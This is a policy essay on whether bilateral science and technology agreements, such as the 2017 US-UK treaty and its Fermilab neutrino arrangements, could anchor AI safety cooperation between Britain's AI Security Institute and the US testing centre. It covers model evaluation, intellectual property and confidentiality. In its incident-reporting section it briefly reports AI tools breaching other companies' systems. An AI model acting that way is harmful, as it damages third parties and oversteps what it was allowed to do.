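# Bilateral science agreements as a basis for AI safety cooperation between allies

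## What science agreements are and what AI safety would ask of them

A bilateral science and technology agreement is a written agreement between two governments that sets the rules for joint research by their agencies, laboratories and universities. It settles in advance who pays, who may bring which equipment across the border, who owns an invention, what stays secret and how either side can leave, so that agencies planning an experiment don't have to negotiate these terms from scratch. The agreement itself rarely starts a project. The United States has 60 science and technology agreements, including some with groups of countries, and more than 2,000 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

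Allied governments now also cooperate on AI safety, the work of finding out what harm advanced AI systems could do and preventing it. So far the US and the UK have done this mostly through memoranda of understanding (MOUs), written statements of intent that are usually not legally binding. Their AI testing institutes announced one in 2024, and the two governments signed a broader one, a Technology Prosperity Deal, in 2025. Existing science agreements are firmer, but governments wrote them with things like fusion reactors and particle beams in mind, and sharing a commercial AI model is different.

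### Why governments sign them

Scientists can work together without a treaty. By the State Department's count, collaborations between British and American researchers had produced 26 Nobel prizes before the two governments signed their first umbrella science agreement in 2017 (Henry, *US and UK Sign First-Ever Umbrella S&T Agreement*, 2017). An umbrella agreement sets general rules for all later joint projects. Two agencies then use an implementing arrangement to apply those rules to one field or project.

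Scientific cooperation needs a formal agreement mainly when public money and property are involved. According to the US Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer*, cooperation that involves neither research and development nor a transfer of money appropriated by Congress proceeds without one. The need is greatest for large shared machines, and US science agencies asked for the 2017 agreement partly to make large projects easier to launch. A common agreement also saves each agency from writing its own terms, and the National Academies counted more than 20 federal agencies with offices that oversee international research.

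Governments also want protection and a fair exchange, and Congress has put both aims into law. Under the statute, which Justia reproduces, negotiators should make sure that science agreements properly protect intellectual property and that access to research facilities and information is as equitable as practicable.

Governments also sign science agreements for diplomatic reasons that have little to do with research needs. The first major agreement between the US and Chinese governments was their science agreement, signed in January 1979, weeks after they established diplomatic relations. An archived State Department page, *Science and Technology Cooperation*, lists stronger political relationships among the purposes of such agreements, alongside advancing knowledge. The department's commitment to this work has looked less certain lately. In April 2025, press reports suggested that it would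 close the office responsible for bilateral science agreements, as China IPR noted in *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025).

None of these motives obliges anyone to do any science. Advocates of the agreement with China count this in its favour, arguing, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the agreement guides cooperation without mandating activity. That is fine for a physicist with a funded proposal, but it is a real limitation when one partner urgently wants a safety test that the other would rather put off.

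### What the text usually contains

The *Japan Science And Technology Agreement* (1988), between the US and Japan, is a good example because it spells out what other texts leave vague. It lists the fields it covers, including life sciences, information science and advanced materials, and the two sides can change the list by mutual agreement. For a joint activity to qualify, both sides must bring strong and complementary research abilities, the subject must matter to both countries, and both should expect a fair share of the benefit. The US-UK agreement has no such list. AI fits within it, and when the two governments signed, the White House named AI among the emerging technologies the agreement was meant to cover.

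The Japanese text has no formula for sharing costs. The partners agree on a split each time, considering who bears the risk, who benefits and who manages the work, and everything depends on legislatures approving the money.

Japan and the US promise each other's visiting researchers "comparable access" to major research programmes and facilities that a government sponsors or supports. Under the US-UK agreement, each government tries to speed the entry of people, equipment, samples and data for joint work. Neither promise covers access to private companies' laboratories.

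Ownership clauses separate what a partner brings to a project (background intellectual property) from what the project creates (project intellectual property). They also protect business-confidential information, meaning commercially valuable secrets that a partner shares in confidence. The remaining results are meant to be published. The US-UK *Agreement on Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2017) makes non-proprietary results available to the "world scientific community" by default.

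Security clauses mostly say that other law still applies. The agreement with Japan rules out the use of any information or equipment that either country has classified for national defence, and it leaves export controls in force. Export controls require permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go abroad, and in the United States they can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a Californian laboratory shows controlled chip technology to a visiting engineer from Osaka, US law treats that as a "deemed export" to Japan. A visit that a science agreement encourages may therefore need a licence.

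Finally, every agreement specifies how long it lasts and how to end it. The agreement with Japan initially ran for five years, and either side could end it with six months' notice. The agreement with Britain runs for ten years, renews automatically, and allows an exit with 90 days' notice. Under both, projects already under way can normally continue after the agreement ends.

### The two testing bodies

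The natural British partner for AI work is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The government's press release announcing the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

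AISI's main work is evaluating models before their release, testing what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that only new legislation could change this.

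The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and has officially been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), its job is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

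CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, although the most capable Western models are American. By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

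### Three tasks

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever copies them can run it. Testers often don't need the weights, because they can send questions to a model that stays on its developer's computers. Joint evaluation between allies therefore need not involve sending weights abroad. It does involve sharing access to the model, test questions and results, and the questions can be sensitive too. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI to measure how far a model helps with work that could be used for good or harm. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that it was essential to hold the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Sharing data openly is good practice in most of science, but it would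 ruin this kind of test.

Speed is the other difficulty. Scale and CAISI had announced their partnership in February 2025, so the first benchmark took 20 months. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If a test shows that a closed model is dangerously good at hacking, defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

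Incident reporting means telling a partner when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). If the next target had been a British hospital, British officials would have needed a report within hours, with enough technical detail to act on. On October 9, 2026 the US government's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That requirement does not by itself ensure that allies are told about the incidents.

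Compute security means protecting AI chips, data centres and the model weights held in them from theft, diversion and misuse. Partners cooperating on it would exchange warnings, security standards and perhaps inspection findings, but the weights should stay where they are.

The table sets the tasks side by side. The times are rough estimates, based on what each task is for.

| Task | What passes between partners | Who owns it | How secret | How fast | Must a company consent? |
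|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation of models | Access to a model, test questions, results | The developer owns the model; whoever wrote the tests owns those | High: trade secrets, unpublished tests, findings about weapons | Days to weeks, before the release date | Yes for an unreleased model; no once anyone can download the weights |
| Incident reporting | An account of what went wrong, with technical details | The developer and the victim hold the facts; a government owns only its own report | High at first, lower once someone has fixed the weakness | Hours to days | Not where its own government requires the report; often yes before details go abroad |
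| Compute security | Warnings of theft or smuggling, standards, inspection findings | Companies own most of the chips, sites and weights; governments own their intelligence | Highest, often classified | Hours for a warning, months or years for a standard | Not for a warning between governments; yes for an inspection, unless a law or licence requires it |

### Public apparatus, private models

The first major project under the US-UK agreement shows how the usual case differs. Fermilab, a US government laboratory in Illinois, planned to send a beam of neutrinos (particles that pass through almost anything) hundreds of miles through the ground to a detector in South Dakota. Britain pledged $88 million. The Department of Energy estimated its own share of construction costs at around $1.5 billion, and by 2017 more than 1,000 scientists and 31 countries were contributing, Henry reported. Governments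 pay for the apparatus, so they can promise each other access to it. The physicists want to publish, and no one is harmed when a rival reads the paper. The experiment takes years, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate.

Science agreements sometimes involve companies. The agreement with Japan lets the two governments admit private firms to joint work. A US-China clean energy centre, which the two governments created in 2009, had participants from industry, universities and national laboratories, and some American firms complained that it ignored their worries about sharing basic technology. But those firms were joining a programme that governments had set up, whereas in AI the subject of study is the company's own unreleased product.

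The most capable American models belong to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of these companies is a party to any science agreement. According to the Department of Energy, only national governments, their ministries and agencies, and international organisations can be parties to a legally binding agreement of this kind. A company can sign a research contract with its own government, as Scale did with CAISI, but that contract does not by itself give a foreign government anything. The US government's own access to models before release has depended on voluntary agreements with developers, so it is hard to see how it could promise that access to the British government.

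AISI's access to new models depends on permission from the developer and, in practice, from the developer's government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, "because they're American companies", as Stan quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Access returned after 17 days. Outsiders could not check the request against the US testing rules, because the White House had finalised its voluntary framework in August without releasing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

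Governments wrote science agreements for research that they pay for and mostly publish. AI safety cooperation would also use them for joint evaluation of AI models, reporting of AI incidents, and protection of chips, data centres and model weights. The agreements may not be able to support all of this work. Where they cannot, two agencies may be able to close the gap with a new implementing arrangement, unless they need the consent of a company, which no such agreement binds.

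## From treaty to joint project: how the legal layers work

To start a joint project under the US-UK science agreement of 2017, officials write further documents, each subject to the one above it. For the neutrino experiment at Fermilab, the US Department of Energy and the British Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) signed an implementing arrangement in April 2019 and added an annex for the project itself in January 2020. Of these three documents, only the 2017 agreement is legally binding.

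| Document | Who signed | Binding? | Who pays | Disputes | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella agreement, 2017 | The two governments | Yes | Left to the implementing arrangements | Arbitration over intellectual property if both sides agree; no general procedure | 90 days |
| Implementing arrangement, 2019 | Department of Energy and BEIS | No | Each side covers its own costs, if it has the money | A steering committee of the two departments | Six months |
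| Project annex, 2020 | The same two departments | No | Britain gives up to £65 million in equipment and work; the US gives specifications, training and assembly | Consultation, under the arrangement's rules | Six months |

### The 2017 agreement, article by article

Jo Johnson, the British science minister, and Judith Garber, an acting assistant secretary at the State Department, signed the agreement in Washington on September 20, 2017, and it took effect the same day. Because the Senate never voted on it, American lawyers would call it an executive agreement, but under international law it is a treaty and binds both governments. The US Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2017) reproduces it in an official series that American courts accept as evidence of the text.

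The agreement is less clear about what the two governments have bound themselves to do. Under Article 1 they "shall develop, support, and facilitate" cooperation in research and technology, on the basis of equality, reciprocity and mutual benefit. This covers engineering, the social sciences, the arts and anything else they later add. But the agreement sets no minimum, so it would be hard to prove a breach by a government that started no projects for years. Article 2 makes all cooperation subject to each country's own laws, so a new American export rule would take precedence over a joint project.

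Article 3 matters most for anyone planning a project, because it requires all cooperation to go through implementing arrangements, which set the procedures, funding and division of costs. Article 4, on the entry of people and equipment, imposes weaker obligations. For instance, the host government need only "work toward" waiving import duty. Articles 5 and 6 refer to the annexes on intellectual property and on security.

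In the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published, Article 7's rule on open results applies unless an implementing arrangement specifies otherwise in writing. Two agencies can therefore keep a set of test questions secret, but they have to say so in the written arrangement.

Under Article 8, the two governments can jointly invite scientists and institutions from other countries, normally at the guests' expense. Article 9 does not affect arrangements that agencies make independently of the agreement. The memorandum between the two AI testing institutes could therefore exist without the agreement, but it would then have none of the agreement's protections.

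Article 10 names the State Department and BEIS as the American and British coordinators. The British government broke up BEIS in 2023 and moved its science work to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also houses AISI. The agreement's British coordinator and the British AI testers are therefore probably in the same department now.

Article 11 covers the agreement's duration, and the first term ends in September 2027. Projects already under way can normally continue after the agreement ends, so they should not immediately lose their legal basis, but the article does not oblige anyone to keep paying for them.

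The agreement has no general procedure for disputes. If two institutions disagree over an invention, they talk first, then their governments talk, and the case goes to binding arbitration only if both governments consent. A government that thinks its partner has lost interest can complain through diplomats.

### What the departments added

The US Department of Energy's *Implementing Arrangement between the Department of Energy of the United States* sets out what the agencies "intend" or "are expected to" do, whereas the 2017 agreement sets out what the governments "shall" do. The arrangement's closing section rules out any legally binding obligation between the agencies.

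The arrangement's promise to cooperate is only a statement of intent, but work under it counts as cooperation under the 2017 agreement, so that treaty's binding rules on inventions and confidential information apply. If a British laboratory hands over a trade secret and marks it as confidential in good time, the treaty requires the American side to protect it. This seems to me the best reason for using legal layers.

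The arrangement covers fundamental science, nuclear energy, the cybersecurity of energy systems and many other fields, and the agencies can add more in writing. It was meant partly to fill a gap left by Brexit, because Britain had cooperated with the Department of Energy on fusion through Euratom, the European nuclear community, which it was about to leave.

The agencies made no standing financial commitments. For a project with shared costs, the partners agree on a target and a ceiling. Contributions in kind count towards a partner's share, including work it did before the project began. If one side runs short of money, it should tell the other promptly so that they can discuss a smaller project. Disputes that the participants can't settle go to a steering committee rather than to an outside party. The US energy secretary and the British business secretary, or people they choose, chair the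 committee together.

Leaving this non-binding arrangement takes about twice as much notice as leaving the 2017 treaty. The longer period adds little security, because the arrangement ends when the treaty does, and a government that wanted to leave quickly could end the treaty instead. In either case, unfinished work may continue, and the agencies intend to keep protecting each other's information.

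Companies take part in joint projects through contracts. When an agency hires a contractor for joint work, it should negotiate the right for both agencies to use and disclose the results. Because national courts can enforce contracts, a non-binding arrangement between governments can lead to an enforceable duty on a company, but only if the company chooses to sign.

### From the annex to the laboratory floor

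The neutrino project's two main parts are the Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF), which provides the beam and the underground site, and the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), which provides the detectors. Britain committed £65 million, which made it the largest country investor outside the United States, according to the UK government's *First-ever UK-US Science and Technology Agreement paves the way* (2017). The governments announced the money on the day they signed the umbrella agreement. The implementing arrangement took almost 19 months more and the project annex another nine, a total of 28 months, which is tolerable for an experiment that will run for decades.

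A British minister and the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science signed the annex, but Fermilab and Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) do the work. The STFC runs British national laboratories and funds physics. Fermilab (2020) counted 14 British universities and two STFC laboratories among the contributors.

Britain contributes equipment and labour under the US Department of Energy's *Project Annex to the Implementing Arrangement between the Department of Energy*. This includes three complete cryomodules (the refrigerated sections of a particle accelerator) for PIP-II, an upgrade of Fermilab's machine. Fermilab supplies the specifications and helps with assembly and training. British equipment becomes American property once the Department of Energy confirms in writing that it meets the agreed standard. The annex leaves the detailed parts list and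 delivery schedule to technical coordinators, and the laboratories can record them in planning documents and letters of intent, which are also non-binding.

This loose structure has produced a lot of hardware. STFC's Daresbury Laboratory is responsible for 137 of the 150 detector planes that DUNE needs. Each is a frame of about six metres by two, wound with 24 kilometres of fine wire. The laboratory had finished 50 when it sent the first four directly to Fermilab, according to *UK detector components shipped to US for DUNE experiment*, published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder to which STFC belongs. In early November 2026, crews in South Dakota began building the giant insulated tanks that will hold the detectors, according to CERN's *Construction begins on massive underground neutrino experiment designed to unlock the secrets*. The project now costs $3.3 billion and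 should be complete in 2031, according to Banks (2026), in *Officials hail ‘major milestone’ for US Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment*.

British funding has become less certain, however. UKRI wants to cut STFC's annual spending by £162 million by 2029-30, and it announced its decisions on individual projects on July 27, 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026). PIP-II keeps its full funding until it finishes in 2027-28. For DUNE and the British work on the beam's target, UKRI will reschedule spending and cap it from 2028-29. UKRI's position statement, *What STFC is investing in*, describes Britain as still committed to DUNE, "but at a reduced level of funding in future". UKRI will not prioritise the Electron-Ion Collider, another American project, for any further funding once its current grant ends.

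The cuts do not appear to breach anything. The annex describes a planned contribution of "up to" £65 million, all of it dependent on available funds, and it is unclear whether the cap will bring Britain's contribution below that figure. Fermilab is protected mostly by British physicists' own interest in the data, since they will get less of it if the detector planes arrive late. The project has lasted through two changes of party in the White House and one in Downing Street without an enforceable promise of money at any level.

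### Fusion: a memorandum between two laboratories

Laboratories can also sign their own documents. On June 25, 2026, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs Britain's fusion research. S&P Global (2026) reported that the memorandum provides for joint development projects and sharing "key technical data". According to NEI Magazine, it covers staff exchanges, access to major research facilities, advanced computing and joint work on measuring instruments for ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France.

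A layer of cooperation already existed above the laboratories. The 2019 arrangement includes fusion, and the two energy ministries later formed a partnership whose coordinating committee was due to meet for the first time in early 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *UK and USA team up on fusion development*. The Technology Prosperity Deal also covers fusion, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*. The laboratories signed their own memorandum even though that deal was stalled. A memorandum between two laboratories that already know each other commits little money and gives trade negotiators little to bargain with.

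On September 14, the laboratories went further and signed a declaration of intent to explore linking their AI supercomputers. Researchers would train the same AI models on results from both countries' fusion machines, according to UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026). The scientific case is good because a model trained on only one machine often predicts poorly for another, and the two machines' similar designs make their data easier to combine.

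In the same month that the White House restricted AISI's access to new American models, a US government laboratory was planning to build AI models for fusion jointly with Britain. Public laboratories would build these models using public data and computers, and the models would have much less commercial and military value than a frontier model. The fusion memorandum is therefore not evidence that laboratory-level cooperation on frontier AI would survive a political dispute equally well.

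### AI is already attached to the agreement

On September 25, 2020, the two governments signed a declaration on AI research that expressly builds on the 2017 agreement. Michael Kratsios, then US chief technology officer, signed for the United States, and cabinet ministers Oliver Dowden and Alok Sharma signed for the United Kingdom. The UK government's *Declaration of the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2020) contains plans to use existing research partnerships, recommend priorities and coordinate programmes. The governments also intended to set up a regular dialogue.

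The declaration has no budget, named project or deadline, and it does not mention testing models before release, so it is difficult to credit it with any particular result. The cooperation most relevant to safety came later, under the separate memoranda of 2024 and 2025. The declaration is still a useful precedent because both governments have already treated AI research as a proper subject for the 2017 agreement, so they would not need to amend the treaty to include it.

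### Could AISI and CAISI sign an implementing arrangement?

They probably could, because evaluating a model is research by any ordinary definition and the 2019 energy arrangement already lists testing and evaluation among its activities. Their parent bodies would probably sign for them, with the State Department coordinating on the American side. They could copy much of the energy text. The energy agencies excluded sensitive nuclear technology, such as the know-how for enriching uranium, from their joint research, and an AI arrangement could exclude model weights in the same way.

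The main advantage over a free-standing memorandum would be binding protection for what the two institutes exchange. If AISI lent CAISI an unpublished test that met the treaty's definition of business-confidential information, the US government would have a treaty obligation to protect it. Not every test would meet that definition, which requires some economic or competitive value, so the arrangement should also restrict publication explicitly. The treaty makes openness the default, which a free-standing memorandum does not, so an arrangement that omitted this restriction could in this respect be worse than having no arrangement under the treaty.

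The institutes would also gain in smaller ways. They could finish a joint study after one side had given notice, and they could invite Canada's or Japan's testers under Article 8. AISI could count its existing tests and staff time as its share of a project, much as STFC contributes detector planes.

The contract clause may be worth more than any of these. If CAISI's agreements with developers allowed AISI to see the results too, Britain would no longer have to ask for them as a favour each time. Developers might refuse, particularly while their agreements with CAISI remain voluntary, and a White House that wanted to review models first could tell CAISI to leave the clause out.

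An arrangement on the energy model would still provide no funding. Each institute would pay its own costs, and CAISI's small budget also has to cover its domestic work. A project annex could set out a budget, but as the neutrino experiment shows, that budget would be a plan that either government could later reduce.

An arrangement would also not give either institute power over companies. If one had been in force in September 2026, the White House could still have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models. The companies could still have agreed without breaking a promise to Britain, because they had made none. The six-month notice period would not have helped, since a government can stop cooperating for a few weeks without formally withdrawing. British officials could have called a meeting of the steering committee, but the 17-day interruption might have ended before the committee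 could meet.

A deadline for sharing safety findings is the easiest gap to fill on paper. The treaty sets a few time limits for intellectual property, such as a six-month limit on delaying publication while a partner protects its rights in an invention, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Neither the treaty nor the energy documents set a time limit for sharing a safety finding. AISI and CAISI could add one to an implementing arrangement, for example five working days to share the results of a completed test. They could even try to make it binding, since Article 3 does not require implementing arrangements to be non-binding. The deadline could sensibly cover test results and methods that the institutes hold themselves, as long as their agreements with developers allowed them to share these, but it could not guarantee that a company would give them the model to test.

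## Intellectual property and confidential business information

If AISI and CAISI signed an implementing arrangement under the 2017 US-UK agreement, the agreement's Annex I would determine who owned their joint work, except where they had agreed otherwise. The annex uses the definition of intellectual property in the 1967 convention that created the World Intellectual Property Organization. That definition covers inventions, written works and almost anything else that people produce by thinking. It is broad enough to include a set of AI tests, but the annex's rules suit inventions much better than tests.

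### Who owns an invention

Suppose a physicist from Daresbury spends a year at Fermilab and invents a better connector for a particle detector. Under the annex published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, ownership depends first on who planned the work. If Fermilab planned it alone, the physicist is a "visiting researcher". The two sides can settle the rights before the visit. If they don't, the visitor's rights and royalties depend on Fermilab's policies.

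If the two laboratories planned the work together, the physicist doesn't count as a visiting researcher, even while working at the same desk in Illinois. Britain then owns the invention because it employs the inventor. If the physicist and a Fermilab colleague invent the connector together, the two governments own it jointly.

These rules apply only between the governments. National law determines whether a ministry, a laboratory or a university holds the British share. Each government must also make sure, by contract if necessary, that its participants don't block the partner's rights.

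Unless the partners agree otherwise, each government may use the results of joint work in its own territory and let others use them there, which makes ownership less important. This seems to include inventions that the other side owns outright. For example, the US government could license a company in Ohio to make the connector even if Britain owned it.

The two governments have to agree on how to split intellectual property rights in the rest of the world. They consider how much each side contributed and how much effort it put into obtaining patents and licences. The annex has no formula for the split and no way to resolve a deadlock unless both governments accept arbitration.

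A government whose researchers make an invention must promptly tell the other government and give it the documents it needs to claim its rights. If only one country's law protects a piece of intellectual property, the partners must discuss it immediately, and either can have the project stopped if they haven't agreed within three months. Rights under the annex continue after the agreement ends.

A separate rule for written results gives each government a free, permanent, worldwide licence to copy, translate and publicly distribute the articles, reports and books that come directly from joint work. This is nearly harmless for physicists, who want people to read their papers.

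### How a secret gets protection

Information is business-confidential under the annex only if someone who has it could gain money or a competitive advantage from it, it is not generally known or publicly available, and its owner has not already shared it without requiring confidentiality.

Someone must also identify the information as confidential "in a timely fashion". The annex does not define "timely", prescribe a label or specify who must apply it. Once the information qualifies, both governments and their participants must protect it in line with their own laws. The strength of the protection therefore depends on each country's laws, including its freedom of information rules.

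The *Japan Science And Technology Agreement* allows partners to share confidential information only after agreeing to do so in writing, and the owner must normally mark it beforehand. If the information comes out of the joint work, the owner should mark it immediately. Unmarked material counts as unprotected, although an owner who forgot can still send a written notice within a reasonable time. These rules make more work for the laboratories, but later disputes over whether something was secret are less likely.

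Annex I also requires protection for background intellectual property that a partner "furnished" to a project, but it gives the other partner no licence to use it. For example, a British laboratory that brings an existing design to a joint experiment keeps its rights to the design, and American colleagues who need it for the next experiment have to negotiate a licence.

### The dispute with Japan

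American officials argued about such rules with Japan for most of the 1980s. The White House science office had hoped the first agreement, signed in 1980, would bring some payment for the scientific information Japan had received free from the United States since 1945. Later the main complaint was that Japanese researchers could work in American universities and federally funded laboratories, while few Americans could get into the companies that did much of Japan's best research.

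Officials preparing the American position wanted to decide what Japan's government should do in exchange for access to the federal laboratories. In the meantime, Washington kept the old agreement in force with short extensions, two years in 1985 and six months in 1987. American officials had raised their concerns with Japan at many meetings, apparently without suggesting solutions.

An early American draft of the treaty called on Japan to increase its support for open academic research and graduate training, and planned a separate annex on security. The treaty that President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Noboru Takeshita signed in Toronto on June 20, 1988 contains neither, which suggests that Tokyo resisted both. Instead, both countries promise to contribute in proportion to their scientific strengths, and a single article on security starts from the principle that basic research should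 stay open.

Washington did better on inventions. When a visiting scientist invented something, the host could claim the rights at home and in third countries, and the visitor's side could claim them only in its own country. If the host had made a "major and substantial" contribution to the programme, it could claim the rights in every country. These terms probably favoured the United States, since many more Japanese researchers worked in American laboratories than the other way round.

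In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan said the agreement was based on "mutual and equitable contributions and benefits". Mervis reported in *Reagan Aides Question His Pact With Japan* that White House hardliners, including members of the science office, doubted it at once. Deborah Wince, who handled international affairs in that office, warned that in the past the Japanese had "promised to do something and then didn't follow through". But William Graham, who ran the office, counted the agreement among the administration's major accomplishments.

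Wince had a reasonable point about enforcement, because the treaty has committees but no penalty for a country that fails to open its laboratories. A high-level committee was to meet every year and report on access, and a task force was to count how many researchers each country had in the other's programmes. A count at least gives the two countries better evidence than anecdotes when they disagree. In 1999 the two countries dropped the requirement that the committees meet annually.

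They also rewrote the invention rules that year. A visiting inventor would receive rights and royalties under the host's standard terms, much as the US-UK annex later provided. Partners in joint research would have to agree on rights before starting. If they couldn't agree within nine months, they could refer the matter to a committee, and if that also failed, the research would not begin. The US-UK annex instead lets partners start work and settle foreign rights later. Scientists probably prefer that, but the Japanese approach avoids a dispute over rights to an invention that has already become valuable.

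### Fusion and the secrets suppliers bring

Ownership is more complicated in fusion because private suppliers make many of the parts. The 2006 ITER agreement between China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States separates background intellectual property from "generated" intellectual property, which comes from the project itself.

A member can own the intellectual property it generates in ITER work, but must give the other members a free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. If another member wants to use it in a commercial fusion plant, the owner must offer a licence on terms no worse than those it gives anyone else.

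Background property stays with its owner. If a member builds a patented technique into a part for ITER and the other members need that technique to run or repair the machine, they get a free licence to use it for publicly funded fusion research. Trade secrets get stronger protection. The ITER Organization may use them to build, operate and maintain the reactor, but a member that wants them for its own research programme may have to pay for a licence or buy the finished part. For commercial fusion, the owner's side only has to make its best efforts to offer terms.

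It is hard to decide where background intellectual property ends. A company that has welded vacuum vessels for 20 years may improve its method while filling an ITER order, which gives it an obvious reason to describe the improvement as prior knowledge. Good records from before the contract help, but they require the company to write down secrets it may prefer not to record.

AI developers would have similar worries about their models, but the ITER approach has one attractive feature for them. Suppliers give the project only the secret information it needs for a defined job.

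### China: the same clauses, a different outcome

The intellectual property annex that the US and China signed in September 2018 (published in the US Department of State's treaty series) is almost word for word the same as the 2017 US-UK annex, including its rules on visitors, joint ownership, territories and confidential information. Cooperation with China deteriorated anyway, so good ownership clauses are not enough to sustain cooperation.

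China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property, describes a conflict between the science agreement and Chinese law. The agreement called for sharing rights in joint work, but under China's technology import regulations, an improvement to imported technology belonged to whoever made it. If an American laboratory licensed a battery coating to a Chinese institute for a joint project and the institute improved it, the institute could claim the improvement. The laboratory would also have been liable if the institute's use of the coating infringed someone else's patent.

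China's science ministry negotiated the agreement, but the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the regulations, which ranked higher in Chinese law, so the ministry couldn't fix the conflict by itself. American patent officials had noticed the problem by 2016, when a congressional audit office mentioned it in a report on clean energy cooperation.

In March 2018 the US government challenged the regulations at the World Trade Organization. The annex followed in September, with two provisions that the British text lacks. Under the first, Chinese or American rules on licensing technology from abroad must not stop participants from getting the rights the annex gives them. Under the second, any agreement on a visiting researcher's rights must be consistent with rules on paying employees for their inventions.

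According to China IPR, the annex merely side-stepped the conflict. The licensing provision seems to address it more directly than that, but it was still a promise in an agreement that Chinese regulations outranked. The State Council changed the regulations in March 2019, a change China IPR attributes to the trade case. When a partner's domestic law conflicts with a science agreement, getting the law changed seems better than drafting the agreement to avoid the conflict.

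Other complaints concerned who benefited. According to the Congressional Research Service, American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents in 2017 that were tied to projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. This number shows that someone should have been tracking the patents all along, but not that anyone broke the ownership rules. Chinese inventors may have been entitled to many of the patents, and American institutions may have failed to claim their share.

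American critics also complained that China did not share its own data and samples in return. China reportedly withheld influenza strains that the US needed for vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. China's 2021 data security law made sharing even harder. An ownership annex doesn't solve this problem, because it divides up what partners create together but doesn't require either of them to share materials such as virus samples. AISI has a similar problem getting access to unreleased models.

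According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), some critics raised military risks, arguing that balloon technology from a 2018 project between the two countries' weather agencies resembled that of Chinese spy balloons. Supporters pointed to the health research. In CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, Seligsohn and Kennedy cite a long joint study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and cooperation on influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. They consider the benefits equitably shared and the 2018 protections robust. China IPR's account of what the annex left unresolved seems more convincing to a sceptic than their view of the protections, but the health benefits are large enough that ending all cooperation would have been a poor remedy.

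### The lapse and the narrower agreement

The agreement was due to expire in August 2023. The State Department asked for only six more months, saying that it needed authority to negotiate stronger terms and that Chinese science policy threatened American security and intellectual property (Hong Kong Free Press, *US seeks to extend China science accord but only briefly for now*, 2023). A second six-month extension followed, and the agreement lapsed on August 27, 2024.

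The United States and China signed a renewal of their science and technology agreement on December 13, 2024, three and a half months after it lapsed. They backdated the new five-year term to the day of the lapse, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). They had also backdated the 2018 extension, which they finished signing on September 22 after the agreement ended on August 26. Backdating formally restores the legal cover, but it doesn't help a laboratory that had to decide during the gap whether to ship a sample.

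The new agreement is much narrower. According to the State Department, it covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing (ABC News, *US updates a science and technology pact with China*). It also covers only work between the two governments. According to CSIS, Washington had always read the old agreement that way, but Beijing had thought it also supported university and other non-governmental research.

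Some of the additions respond to the earlier complaints. Under the new terms, neither government should arbitrarily detain visiting researchers or stop them from leaving the country. A new annex covers transparency and reciprocity in government data, although agencies can choose whether to use it. The South China Morning Post reported that more US government agencies now review current and proposed projects.

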